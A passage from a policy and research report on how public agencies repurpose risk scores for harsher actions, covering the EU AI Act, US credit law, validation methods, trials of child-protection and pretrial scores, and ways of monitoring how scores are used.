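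They also argue that their rule would help research, because people are more willing to share data when they trust that it will be used only for the purpose they agreed to. That is plausible for medical volunteers, but it matters less for benefit claimants and prisoners, who usually have no choice about being in the records.

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their "intended purpose", which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. An agency that builds its own score is usually both provider and deployer.

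The Act's strictest duties for lawful systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including deciding who can get essential public benefits and assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements.

Changing a system's use can transfer these duties. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. The current text, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces, also requires the original provider to help by handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a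 high-risk one. An agency that does so anyway takes on the provider's duties without being entitled to the original provider's help.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes the case the rule fits best, in which someone takes a system designed for a low-risk use and applies it in a high-risk area. Many harsher uses of a score don't involve a move from low risk to high risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help identify those that do. The guidelines are not binding, and the table applies them to changes an agency might make without altering the model.

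| Change | Does the agency become a provider by changing the purpose? |
|---|---|
| A score that finds people who need preventive care now decides who gets it | Yes, because the new use is high-risk and the old one was not |
| A benefit-fraud flag for file review now suspends payments | No, because both uses are high-risk |
| The agency lowers the threshold for the same action | No |
| The agency removes an official's check | Usually not, because human involvement doesn't change the category |
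| A family-support score now triggers child-protection investigations | Probably not, because the list doesn't name such investigations |
| A fixed matching rule triggers a harsher penalty | No, because the Act covers only AI systems |

The second row matters most for benefits. The European Commission gives the example of a system that flags possible fraud in sickness-benefit applications for a human case handler to investigate. It classes this system as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. That protects claimants from the start, but because the system is already high-risk, a later switch to automatic suspension doesn't change its classification.

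Another part of Article 25 might still apply. A deployer also becomes a provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and the Act's definition includes some changes to the intended purpose. But the definition refers to a change to the system itself, so if the agency changes only what its staff do with the score, it can argue that it has modified nothing. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

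Removing a human check could matter if a system on the Act's high-risk list is exempt because it only does narrow or preparatory tasks, such as summarising medical reports that an official will read. Without the official, the exemption might no longer apply. But systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption, so it would rarely cover a score that ranks individuals by risk.

A deployer that doesn't become a provider must still use a high-risk system in line with the provider's instructions. An agency that uses a flag to suspend payments breaks the Act if those instructions confine the flag to file review, but it may not if they allow "fraud management". Providers have a commercial reason to prefer the broader wording. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that markets a system for almost any use can't avoid the high-risk category with a disclaimer in its terms of service, but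 this rule doesn't make the provider describe each permitted action.

These high-risk rules, including Article 25, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| Systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list, such as benefits and criminal justice | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
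| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption is badly designed for repurposed scores. An agency that significantly improves its model in 2028 loses the exemption at once, while one that puts an unchanged model to a harsher use could keep it until 2030.

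### Permissible purposes in American credit law

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows credit bureaus and similar companies to supply reports about individuals, including credit scores, only for listed purposes. These include lending, insurance, hiring and some government licences and benefits. Buyers must certify why they want a report and that they won't use it for anything else.

Individuals can sue over violations, and federal regulators and state attorneys general can take action. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled that people can also sue federal agencies under the Act. Only Congress can change the list of purposes, so a bureau and its customer can't agree to add one. However, a report can also go to anyone the person authorises in writing, and someone who badly needs a job or a home may not feel free to refuse.

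The list is organised by type of transaction, so it still allows some harsher uses. A bank may use a score to offer a customer a loan, and later to review the account and cut the customer's credit limit. But the Act also imposes duties on those who use a report against someone. A lender that refuses credit because of a report must tell the applicant and disclose the score it used. An employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can then point out a mistake before the decision is final, a chance that most people caught by HMRC's first rollout did not have.

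The Act doesn't cover most scores that public agencies build for themselves, because the agencies use their own records and don't supply reports to others. A legislature could regulate public-sector scores in a similar way, with a closed list of permitted actions instead of transactions.

### Contracts and licences

A supplier can also limit the use of a score by contract. The training manuals that reportedly ruled out using COMPAS in sentencing could not bind a judge, but a licence could have barred the corrections department from putting risk scores in presentence reports. The supplier could then have ended the licence if the department broke that term.

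Some licences for AI models already restrict particular uses. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, and requires anyone who passes the model on to keep the restriction. This restriction suits a risk score better than a general ban on misuse, because it specifies both the kind of decision and the lack of human review.

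The person flagged by a score is usually not a party to the contract that restricts its use, and so can't enforce it. The supplier may be reluctant to sue a customer, and the two can agree to drop the restriction at any time.

A public body that supplies data has more independence. The Home Office could have enforced the limit without a court case by making the payroll check a condition of supplying its travel records, then no longer sending matches when HMRC dropped the check.

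### Limiting access to the score

Software can prevent some misuse that a written rule only forbids. In 2005, the computer scientists Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li described purpose-based access control for databases. The database labels each piece of data with its permitted purposes and refuses any request whose attached purpose doesn't match them. Purposes form a tree, so permission for a general purpose also covers the narrower ones below it.

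A label that permits "fraud" would give access to both the official who reads files and the one who stops payments. The software can check that an official's job fits the stated purpose, but it can't detect what the official does after seeing the score, such as quoting it in a later meeting.

An agency could instead build the limit into the system that carries out the action. For example, its payment software could reject any suspension based on a travel flag until an officer had entered the result of a payroll search. An officer in a hurry might enter a false result, but the check would still apply even if the instructions for new staff left it out.

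Withholding the score from those who make the harsher decision, as Allegheny does, works best when other people make the milder one. An investigator can't give too much weight to a number that only the call screener has seen. Withholding doesn't work when the official who uses the score to choose a file also decides whether to suspend the payment. The agency also controls access to the score and can restore it later, perhaps without the families or the public finding out.

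The limits differ most in who can remove them.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | Who can lift or loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR purpose limitation | Data protection authorities, and affected people through complaints and courts | Lawmakers; the agency can also weaken it in advance by writing a broad purpose |
| Intended purpose under the AI Act, from December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities | The provider, by changing its documents and assessing the system again |
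| Permissible purposes in US credit law | Individuals, federal regulators and state attorneys general | Congress |
| Contract or licence | The other party | Both parties together |
| Access controls and withheld scores | The agency's own managers | The agency |

Access controls are the easiest limits for an agency to remove, but the only ones in the table that can stop a misuse before it happens without anyone having to complain. They are more useful if an outside body has to approve changes to them.

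### A purpose statement that would bind

Even a short purpose statement can rule out a harsher use. The table compares the register entry for the child benefit data with an example of a stricter entry.

| | Register entry | A statement that would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The minimum data needed | A match between flight records and child benefit claims, using the rule tested in the pilot |
| Action | Identify claimants who have not reported a change of residency | Send a letter asking for evidence of UK residence; the flag may not stop a payment |
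| Threshold | None given | More than 12 weeks abroad within the last 12 months |
| Decision-maker | No team or role given | HMRC compliance officers trained to read payroll records |
| Check | None given | An officer searches payroll records first and removes anyone with a current UK job |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2030 | 12 months after approval, unless the board renews it |

HMRC's first rollout would have broken four of the six lines in the stricter version: the action, the threshold, the decision-maker and the check. HMRC could still have asked the board for permission to suspend payments, but only openly and before stopping anyone's money.

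The statement also needs to be enforceable. Permission to use the score should end if the agency changes any line of the statement without approval, and the approving body should be able to cut off the data. The statement should be public. If the agency stops a claimant's payment in breach of it, the claimant should be able to have the payment restored while the agency investigates. A separate line could allow researchers to use the scores for evaluation, as long as they don't pass them to anyone who makes decisions about the people concerned.

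The main drawback of requiring a board's approval is delay. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks when its first rollout went wrong, and waiting for a board to meet could have left families without money for longer. The agency should therefore be free to add a check, stop an action or replace it with a milder one immediately, and report the change afterwards. It would need advance approval to remove a check, act more harshly or flag more people.

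This works well for benefit suspensions, where it is usually clear which change is harsher for the claimant. Child protection is harder, because a change that is milder for parents, like Allegheny County's in 2019, can put a child at risk. For child protection scores, the approving body should review both harsher and milder changes, except in an emergency.

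## Validating a score for the action it will trigger

A board deciding whether to approve a harsher use of a score needs more evidence than accuracy figures from the old use. Psychologists have argued about this problem for about a century, because schools and employers keep finding new uses for existing tests.

### Validity for a stated use

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, the main professional rules for tests in the United States. The Standards define validity as the support that theory and evidence give to interpreting scores for a proposed use (Shepard, 2016). Under this definition, no test is valid for every purpose. A mathematics test may be a good basis for placing pupils in the right course but a poor one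 for making a pupil repeat a year. A school that wants to use it to hold pupils back has to justify that use and, if necessary, collect new evidence.

The Standards give the example of a school district that tests whether children are ready for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. Low scorers may struggle in kindergarten, as the test predicts, and still be the children who would gain most from going. The developer has to show that the test measures readiness, and the district has to show that its admissions policy has the benefits the district claims.

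The psychometrician Michael Kane turned this principle into a method for setting out the reasoning from a test to a decision as a chain of claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The table applies this method to a reoffending score that prison staff have used to plan support and that a parole board now wants to use to refuse release.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Does the evidence cover refusing parole? |
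|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded the facts and calculated the score correctly | A check of sample files | Yes, if staff still work the same way |
| Another assessor would have reached a similar score | Repeat assessments | Partly, because a small disagreement can now decide whether someone goes free |
| People with higher scores reoffend more often | Follow-up after release | Only if prisoners answer questions as frankly when the answers can keep them in prison |
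| Refusing parole above the threshold does more good than harm | A comparison of what happens with and without parole | No, because planning support never required it |

An AUC, however high, supports only the claim about reoffending.

Some measurement specialists object that the Standards' definition of validity mixes up what a score means with whether people should use it. A thermometer can be accurate even if the doctor reading it prescribes the wrong drug. Shepard defends the combined definition because people design tests for particular uses, so research has to examine how well a test serves those uses. The dispute is mostly about labels for a public agency, which needs evidence for the use whatever it is called. But the combined definition makes it harder for a supplier to present a study of prediction alone as a full validation.

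US law applies a similar principle to medical devices, including some software that calculates risk. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what a device is for, and the FDA clears or approves it for that intended use. A major change in that use requires a new application, even if the device stays the same.

Requiring a manufacturer to declare a use is only a start. The rule restricts manufacturers but generally leaves doctors free to use a device for something else. That freedom is easier to defend in medicine, where the doctor knows the patient and the patient can usually refuse, than in a benefits office. The FDA also often clears a device because it is similar to one already on sale, not because a trial showed that patients do better. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues,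 2025) reports that more than 90% of the AI tools the FDA has approved lack prospective surveillance.

### A revalidation in seven steps

Suppose a benefits agency has used a flag to choose claims for file review and now wants to use it to suspend payments. The agency could run the following tests in order and stop as soon as the flag fails one.

1. Name the action and its alternative. "Suspend the payment on the day of the flag" is specific enough to test, while "tackle error" is not. Suspension may look good compared with doing nothing but bad compared with a letter that gives the claimant a month to reply.
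2. Choose the outcomes. They should include the harm as well as the aim, such as the weeks that eligible families go without money and the amount of wrong payments stopped. At least one should come from records that the agency's own decisions don't shape.
3. Set the threshold from the costs of the two errors, using the break-even rule. Write it down before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose the threshold that makes the flag look best.
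4. Test the flag on past cases. Take a random sample of the people it would have caught and find out whether each claim was wrong, without counting silence as proof.
5. Run a pilot with the staff, letters and checks that the full scheme will use.
6. Run a trial if possible, in which chance decides who gets the action and who gets the alternative.
7. List the changes that would require a fresh test.

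Testing a flag on past cases requires few resources and can rule out a bad use early. If the break-even point is 40% and 60 of 100 sampled flags are correct, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%, so the flag passes. If only 45 are correct, the plausible range is 35% to 55%, which includes the break-even point, so the test is inconclusive. If 45% of 1,000 sampled flags are correct, the range narrows to between 42% and 48%, and the flag passes. Passing isn't enough to justify suspensions, though, because old case files can't show how families cope when their payments stop.

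A pilot also has to resemble the planned rollout. HMRC's child benefit pilot used experienced staff and a payroll check, so it gave little information about a rollout with temporary staff and no early check.

Not every later change requires the agency to start again from the beginning.

| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| A harsher action | Step 1, naming the action and its alternative |
| A lower threshold | Step 3, setting the threshold |
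| A refitted model or a longer look-back period | Step 4, testing on past cases |
| Less experienced staff, a new letter, or a missing or later check | Step 5, the pilot |
| Many more cases a month | Step 5, the pilot |

The first four steps are probably enough for a friendly phone call. The full procedure is easier to justify when the score will be used to suspend payments, because without it the agency would be experimenting on every flagged family and learning little from the results.

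### MELD and SOFA

In medicine, doctors tested one score again before using it for a much weightier decision, while another was put to a new use without enough evidence to support it.

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic developed MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, to predict survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the veins around the liver. The score uses blood tests, including one for kidney function. The American transplant system wanted a better way to decide who should be offered a donated liver first, because its old rules relied heavily on waiting time and doctors' subjective judgments.

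In 2001, Patrick Kamath and colleagues tested MELD on four other groups of patients with liver disease, more than 2,000 people in total. Its AUC for predicting death within three months ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. In a separate study of 3,437 people on the transplant waiting list, MELD had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the older score. The transplant system adopted MELD in February 2002.

Predicting death within three months suited the decision, since patients likely to die that soon need a transplant most urgently. But these tests measured risk, not how much a transplant would help. Later research found that patients with MELD scores below 15 were more likely to die in the year after a transplant than similar patients who stayed on the list. In 2005, the system began offering livers to patients with scores of 15 or more across a wider area before offering them to local patients with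 lower scores.

MELD also underestimated the risk for women, partly because they tend to have less muscle, which makes their kidneys look healthier on the test than they are. A revised version adopted in 2023 adds points for women. Testing MELD before adopting it prevented neither problem, but the people running the system kept collecting data on outcomes and changed the rules when they found the problems.

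SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, rates six organ systems from 0 to 4. The specialists who created it in the 1990s wanted to describe how organ failure develops in intensive care, not to predict who would die. Several American states later put SOFA into their plans for rationing ventilators in an emergency. Under New York's 2015 guidelines, an adult scoring above 11 would fall into the lowest priority group.

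Some evidence favoured SOFA. Health Data Management's *Data analysis shows ICU scores accurate in predicting risk of death* describes a study of more than 560,000 intensive care stays, in which SOFA and two other scores predicted death accurately when used outside their original purposes. The researchers said their findings supported using the scores to adjust for risk across whole populations, but they wanted thorough validation before anyone reused a score.

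Ventilator rationing gave SOFA the harder task of ranking people who were all ill enough to need a ventilator. In 2021, Robert Raschke and colleagues tested it on 675 such patients with COVID-19 pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.59, not much better than chance, and age alone did better, at 0.66. All these patients had failing lungs, so the lung part of the score probably did little to separate those who would die from those who would survive.

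SOFA's errors also differed by race. In a study of more than 100,000 hospital stays, Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. Rationing by SOFA would have wrongly kept about 9% of Black patients out of the highest priority group. One likely reason is that SOFA adds points for poor kidney function even when the cause is a long-standing condition, which is more common among Black Americans.

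New York did not put its rationing plan into force in 2020, but the state had written SOFA into the plan five years before anyone tested the score on patients with COVID-19. Researchers could have tested it on earlier patients who needed ventilators, without rationing anything.

### A child-protection trial with hospital records

Tests of predictive accuracy, like those for MELD and SOFA, don't show whether people make better decisions when they have a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five child-protection workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see a score like Allegheny County's for a random half of households. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group, so the researchers could follow children over time.

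The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm with a single index based on hospital records, which combined six kinds of visit, including visits for injuries, emergencies and suspected maltreatment.

| Result | Effect of making the score available |
|---|---|
| Combined index of harm | 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046) |
| Hospital admissions for injury | 21% lower (p = 0.068) |
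| Share of children investigated | No detectable change from about 30% |
| Removals from home | No detectable change, but the trial was too small to rule one out |

The fall in the harm index is about a ninth of the gap between children the county removed during the trial and children it did not. The evidence for this fall is reasonable but not overwhelming. The evidence for the injury result is weaker, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

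Workers did not investigate more of the children with high scores. They seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's history and spent more of the discussion on what had changed. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the score had been available, which suggests they had become better at recognising which children were safe.

This is good evidence for showing a score to a team that is free to disagree with it, but poor evidence for letting the score trigger an investigation, because the benefit did not come from following the score. Grimon and Mills could not test automatic decisions, since state law requires some investigations and rules out others whatever the score, so they estimated the results of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the estimated outcomes were no better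 than those workers achieved with the score, and the rule would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children.

They also considered a rule like Allegheny County's default for the highest scores. Among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. A mandatory rule would therefore have added little once workers had the score.

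The trial provides even less evidence about removing children. Investigators did not see the score, and the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change in removals.

The Northampton County trial came closer to that decision. Showing supervisors the score led to more foster-care placements among the highest-risk children. Baron and colleagues also report more services for these children, fewer later reports of maltreatment and no sign of wider racial disparities.

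The fall in reports is encouraging, but a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents, so the fall could partly reflect the separation itself. It also doesn't show whether the child was better off overall. The trial randomised access to the score, not foster care, so the fall could have come from the extra services. A county that wanted to use the score as grounds for removal would need to follow the children's health, schooling and safety for years.

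### One pretrial score in two places

Two American trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. The score comes with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail, based on a formula each area can adapt.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from Dane County, Wisconsin, where court staff gave the judge the PSA only if the case number was even. The figures below are calculated from the paper's counts.

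| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 943 | 948 |
| No cash bail required | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Seeing the PSA made little difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards.

The trial can also help show whether the judge made fewer mistakes, although nobody can observe what a person held on bail would have done without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) solves part of this problem by using random assignment, which should put about the same share of people who would offend without bail in each group. If fewer people in one group avoid bail and then offend, the judge must have required bail from more of those who would have offended. The share of people who avoided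 bail and then committed a new crime was 22.4% without the PSA and 21.3% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors.

They also estimated what would happen if the county always followed the PSA's recommendations. The judge, without seeing the PSA, had disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher. Always following it would tend to require bail from more people who would not have offended if released without bail. The trial never applied the recommendations automatically, so the researchers could calculate only a range for the difference between the PSA and the judge. For missed court dates and violent crime, the PSA did worse than the judge even at the end of the range most favourable to it. This is evidence against making the PSA's recommendations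 binding.

In Utah, the PSA had a different effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in four counties with 9,855 cases. Judges required cash bail much more often than the PSA recommended. The paper's counts imply that judges released people without cash bail in about 18% of cases when they didn't have the PSA and 24% when they did.

The score therefore hardly affected a judge who was already more lenient than its recommendations, but it made much harsher judges somewhat more lenient. A county can't assume it will get the same results as a trial elsewhere, even if it uses the same score for the same decision. Neither trial provides evidence about using the PSA at sentencing, where the decision and its aims are different.

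Trials like these can also mislead if the same person decides cases in both groups. A judge who sees the score in every second case may learn from it and decide the other cases differently, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate other ways of assigning cases and examines how judges' behaviour can bias the estimated effect.

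### When the harsh action can't be randomised

No ethics board would let a county remove children from their parents at random. New York's child-welfare agency said it wasn't feasible even to design an experiment on its extra reviews. But an agency can often randomise something other than the harsh action. Trials in Northampton and Dane counties randomised only who saw the score, and officials still made every decision.

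An agency can also randomise leniency. In the Manhattan Bail Project of the early 1960s, staff identified defendants who seemed safe to release, then gave the judge their recommendations for only a random part of the group. A benefits agency that plans to suspend every flagged payment could similarly send a random share of flagged claimants a letter and keep paying them. Nobody would be treated more harshly than under the original plan.

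This is a version of a holdout group, a random set of people for whom an agency doesn't act on the score. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues study such groups as a way to keep a model accurate after people start acting on its predictions. Their example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Women in the holdout group receive ordinary care without the score. A larger group makes the new model more accurate but leaves more women without the score's help. The best size in this case is about 10,000 women.

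Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without a holdout group can be unethical, because everyone then gets worse predictions as the model ages. The argument is even stronger for penalties, since people in the holdout group are spared a possible mistake. If an agency flagged 24,000 claimants and kept paying a random 5% of them during its enquiries, the holdout group would have 1,200 people. That is enough to estimate the share of flagged claimants who are eligible to within about three percentage points, and to find out whether suspending payments makes people reply sooner.

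Holdout groups are harder to defend when leniency puts someone else at risk. A child left in a home that officials believe is dangerous could die, and a released defendant could harm someone. In such cases, an agency should limit the experiment to people near the threshold, about whom officials are unsure.

An agency that can't randomise people may be able to randomise the order in which its offices introduce the new action. In this staggered rollout, researchers compare the offices that have started with those still waiting. This avoids treating neighbours differently, but the results may be imprecise if there are only a few offices. The comparison also ends when the last office starts, so it can miss harms that take years to appear.

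A regression discontinuity design can estimate an action's effect without randomisation. It compares people just above a threshold with people just below it, who should be similar except that only one group gets the action. The estimate applies to people near the threshold, which is what an agency needs when deciding whether to move the threshold a little. It doesn't show the effect on people with much higher scores, and it becomes less reliable if officials often override the score or adjust its inputs to get the result they want.

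Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues extended this design to models and thresholds that change over time. In one simulation, a clinic raised its threshold from 10% to about 18% to avoid referring more patients than it could handle. The method estimated that referral increased attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true figure of 24.7. They have tested it only on simulated outcomes. The method also assumes that the action stays the same, so it could not combine results for a letter with results for a suspension.

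Imai and colleagues used another approach to study bail itself in Utah, where judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the same files, so they could compare people who looked alike on paper but received different decisions. This works only if the remaining differences between judges' decisions are unrelated to how risky the defendants were, an assumption that would be much less plausible if judges had met them.

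The analysis considers four kinds of defendant: those who would stay out of trouble with or without bail, those who would offend either way, those whom bail would stop from offending, and those whom it would push into offending. A county that wants to justify bail needs to know how many defendants are of each kind, but a risk score can't separate those whom bail would stop from those who would offend anyway.

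All these methods take time. The Northampton trial lasted 14 months and the Colorado trial 17, while an agency can rewrite a letter or drop a check in an afternoon. A larger caseload can also undermine a result, even if the written procedure stays the same, because a team that handles 4,000 cases carefully may not have enough trained staff or phone lines for 24,000. An agency could expand in stages, keeping a holdout group at each stage and stopping if the share of wrong flags rises above the limit it set at the start.

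## Monitoring what a score is used for

An agency that expands a scheme in stages needs to know whether it is still running the process it tested. It can't learn this by monitoring the model's accuracy. If a benefits agency starts responding to flags with an immediate suspension instead of a letter, the measured accuracy stays the same, because the model still flags the same cases.

During its first child benefit rollout, HMRC counted compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC had no direct measures or targets for how claimants were faring. It did not notice the longer look-back period because the travel data matched about the same share of claimants as in the pilot.

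### What a usage log should hold

A usage log records what happens each time someone uses a score. Six fields would reveal the kinds of repurposing described so far.

| Field | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Name, role and team, including anyone who got a copy | A new decision-maker |
| Threshold | The cut-off or matching rule, and the facts that triggered the flag | A lower threshold or a longer look-back period |
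| Check | Who did it, when, and what they found | A missing, weaker or later check |
| Action | The exact step and its date | A new or harsher action |
| Result | Whether the flag was right, and on what evidence | More wrong flags, often after a lower threshold or a lost check |
| Reversal | What the agency undid, when and why | A harsher action taken on evidence that doesn't support it, and how long people lived with the mistake |

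If HMRC had logged the dates of the absence behind each flag, a single absence from 2021 would have shown that the rule no longer covered only the last 12 months. Dates also show whether a payroll check was done before or after a suspension. The log should include the version of any letter, since HMRC couldn't say how many claimants had received its 14-page form.

The result field should separate people whose evidence showed that a claim was wrong from people who never replied. Otherwise, the log would have the same flaw as the Ombudsman's 20% figure for Robodebt, which counted people who never replied as owing a debt.

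A log can record that a prison sent a score to a prosecutor, but not that someone mentioned the score in a meeting or that it swayed a judge. The log is also a list of people under suspicion, which officials could misuse as the Dutch tax office misused its fraud list. An agency should let only auditors and analysts see it, and remove the names once appeals are over.

### Detecting a fall in correct flags

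Suppose an agency confirmed 54% of the flags in its pilot, as HMRC did, and now compares each batch of completed cases with that figure. The share will vary by chance even if nothing has changed. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a batch of n cases is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / n)

A common rule in quality control is to raise an alarm when a result is more than three standard errors from the expected figure. The last column of the table shows how often this rule would detect a true fall to 38%, the share in HMRC's first rollout.

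| Completed cases | Standard error | Alarm if the confirmed share is below | Chance of catching a fall to 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 percentage points | 39% | 59% |
| 200 | 3.5 percentage points | 43% | 94% |

If the true share is still 54%, each batch has about a 1 in 740 chance of setting off a false alarm. With a new batch checked every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 7%.

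The calculation assumes that completed cases are typical of all cases, but HMRC's were not. HMRC cleared eligible claimants quickly but took months to confirm that others were ineligible. By the end of December 2025, it had finished 93% of the enquiries that went in the claimant's favour and only 10% of those that didn't. On these figures, it had found the claimant ineligible in only about 6% of completed cases, so the chart would have raised an alarm even if the flags were as good as in the pilot.

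A fair comparison is possible only once nearly all the cases opened in a given week are closed. For HMRC, that meant waiting until at least February, although it had suspended its last payments in this rollout in October. The agency could instead compare the share of people it cleared within, say, six weeks of flagging them with the pilot's share. This would give an earlier warning, but only if the log recorded when each person was flagged and cleared.

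### Signals that arrive sooner

Some signs of trouble can be spotted without knowing whether the flags were right. In HMRC's pilot, the payroll check removed 13% of matches. If it had kept working at that rate in the rollout, the chance of it removing nobody from the first 50 cases would have been about 1 in 800. Staff had dropped the check, and an outside auditor with access to the log could have noticed in the first week.

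The numbers of new cases and phone calls are also available immediately. The National Audit Office later compiled HMRC's weekly figures.

| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Calls handled | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 141 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 403 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 1,486 | 12% |
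| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13% |

New enquiries rose more than fivefold in a week in mid-September. HMRC expected more calls as it expanded, so the total number of calls didn't alarm it, but by the week of 29 September calls were also rising faster than open enquiries. Around the middle of October, HMRC realised it needed to act. It opened about 14,600 enquiries, more than half of all those it opened, after the week in which the ratio of calls to open enquiries first reached 13%.

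The signal was less clear at the time, because the ratio had also reached 10% in mid-August, when HMRC had fewer than 900 open enquiries, and nobody had worked out what a normal figure would be. Calls are therefore a better reason to look at some files than to stop a scheme automatically. HMRC was also somewhat reassured that complaints had not increased. But those figures covered all of child benefit, which goes to 6.9 million families, so a surge among 24,000 of them could easily go unnoticed. An agency should count calls, complaints and reversals separately for each action.

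A cap on new cases limits the harm while the agency waits for results. The number of people affected before an alarm is roughly the number of new cases a week multiplied by the weeks until results arrive. If results take 20 weeks, an agency that suspends 5,000 payments a week will have suspended 100,000 before it learns that the flags are poor. A cap of 50 a week, as in HMRC's 2026 restart, would reduce that to 1,000, which is still more than enough cases for the chart.

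### When acting on a score changes the data

Many actions change the outcome that a score predicts, although stopping a payment doesn't change whether the claimant lives abroad. Suppose a score correctly predicts that 1,000 families each have a 40% risk of a child's removal if they get no help. A county helps 800 of them, which halves their risk. Courts then remove a child from 160 of the families who got help and 80 of the other 200. That is 24% overall, so the score seems much too high even though it was right.

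The county could check the score using only the families it did not help. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* why this can mislead in hospitals. If doctors mostly treat patients with high scores, the untreated patients mostly have low ones, so their overall error rate is a poor measure of how accurate the high scores are. Feng and colleagues therefore compare predictions with outcomes among untreated patients at each level of the score. In the example, 80 of the 200 families who scored 40% and got no help had a child removed, which matches the prediction.

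The method needs one of two assumptions. One is that, among people with the same score, the decision to act is unrelated to what would have happened without the action. This assumption fails if the county helps the families that seem worst off, in which case perhaps only 30% of those left alone would have a child removed. The comparison can also adjust for other recorded facts that influenced the decision, but not for an impression that nobody wrote down.

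Under the alternative assumption, the true risk at a score can differ from the share among families left alone, as long as the gap stays the same size. If the true risk at that score rises from 40% to 50%, the share among families left alone rises from 30% to 40%. The chart still shows the ten-point rise, although both its figures are too low.

Feng and colleagues track these differences with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart. For each date when the model might have started to go wrong, the chart adds up the differences between actual and expected outcomes since then. It raises an alarm when the largest total passes a limit. The totals can reveal a lasting change that looks like chance in any one week. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues set the limit to give a 10% risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

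In the main simulations, the chart was slower to detect a problem when doctors trusted the score more. The model had become least accurate for high-risk patients, and doctors who trusted it treated most of those patients, which left few untreated high-risk patients to compare. The researchers also replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients through a model that predicts nausea after an operation. They monitored from December 2019, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. The cause could have been new rules on anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic, or the virus itself.

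The chart raised no alarms while the nausea model was repeatedly retrained, even though the model's AUC rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. This suggests good calibration, but it doesn't show that the model's ranking is useful.

Repurposing can break both assumptions. If an agency drops a check or adopts a harsher action, officials may start leaving different people alone, which changes the gap the same day. On the chart, this change in the agency's behaviour could look like a decline in the model, or it could offset a real decline and hide it. The usage log would at least show the date of the change. If the agency acts on everyone above the threshold, nobody is left for comparison, so the agency needs a holdout group.

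### Public registers and inventories

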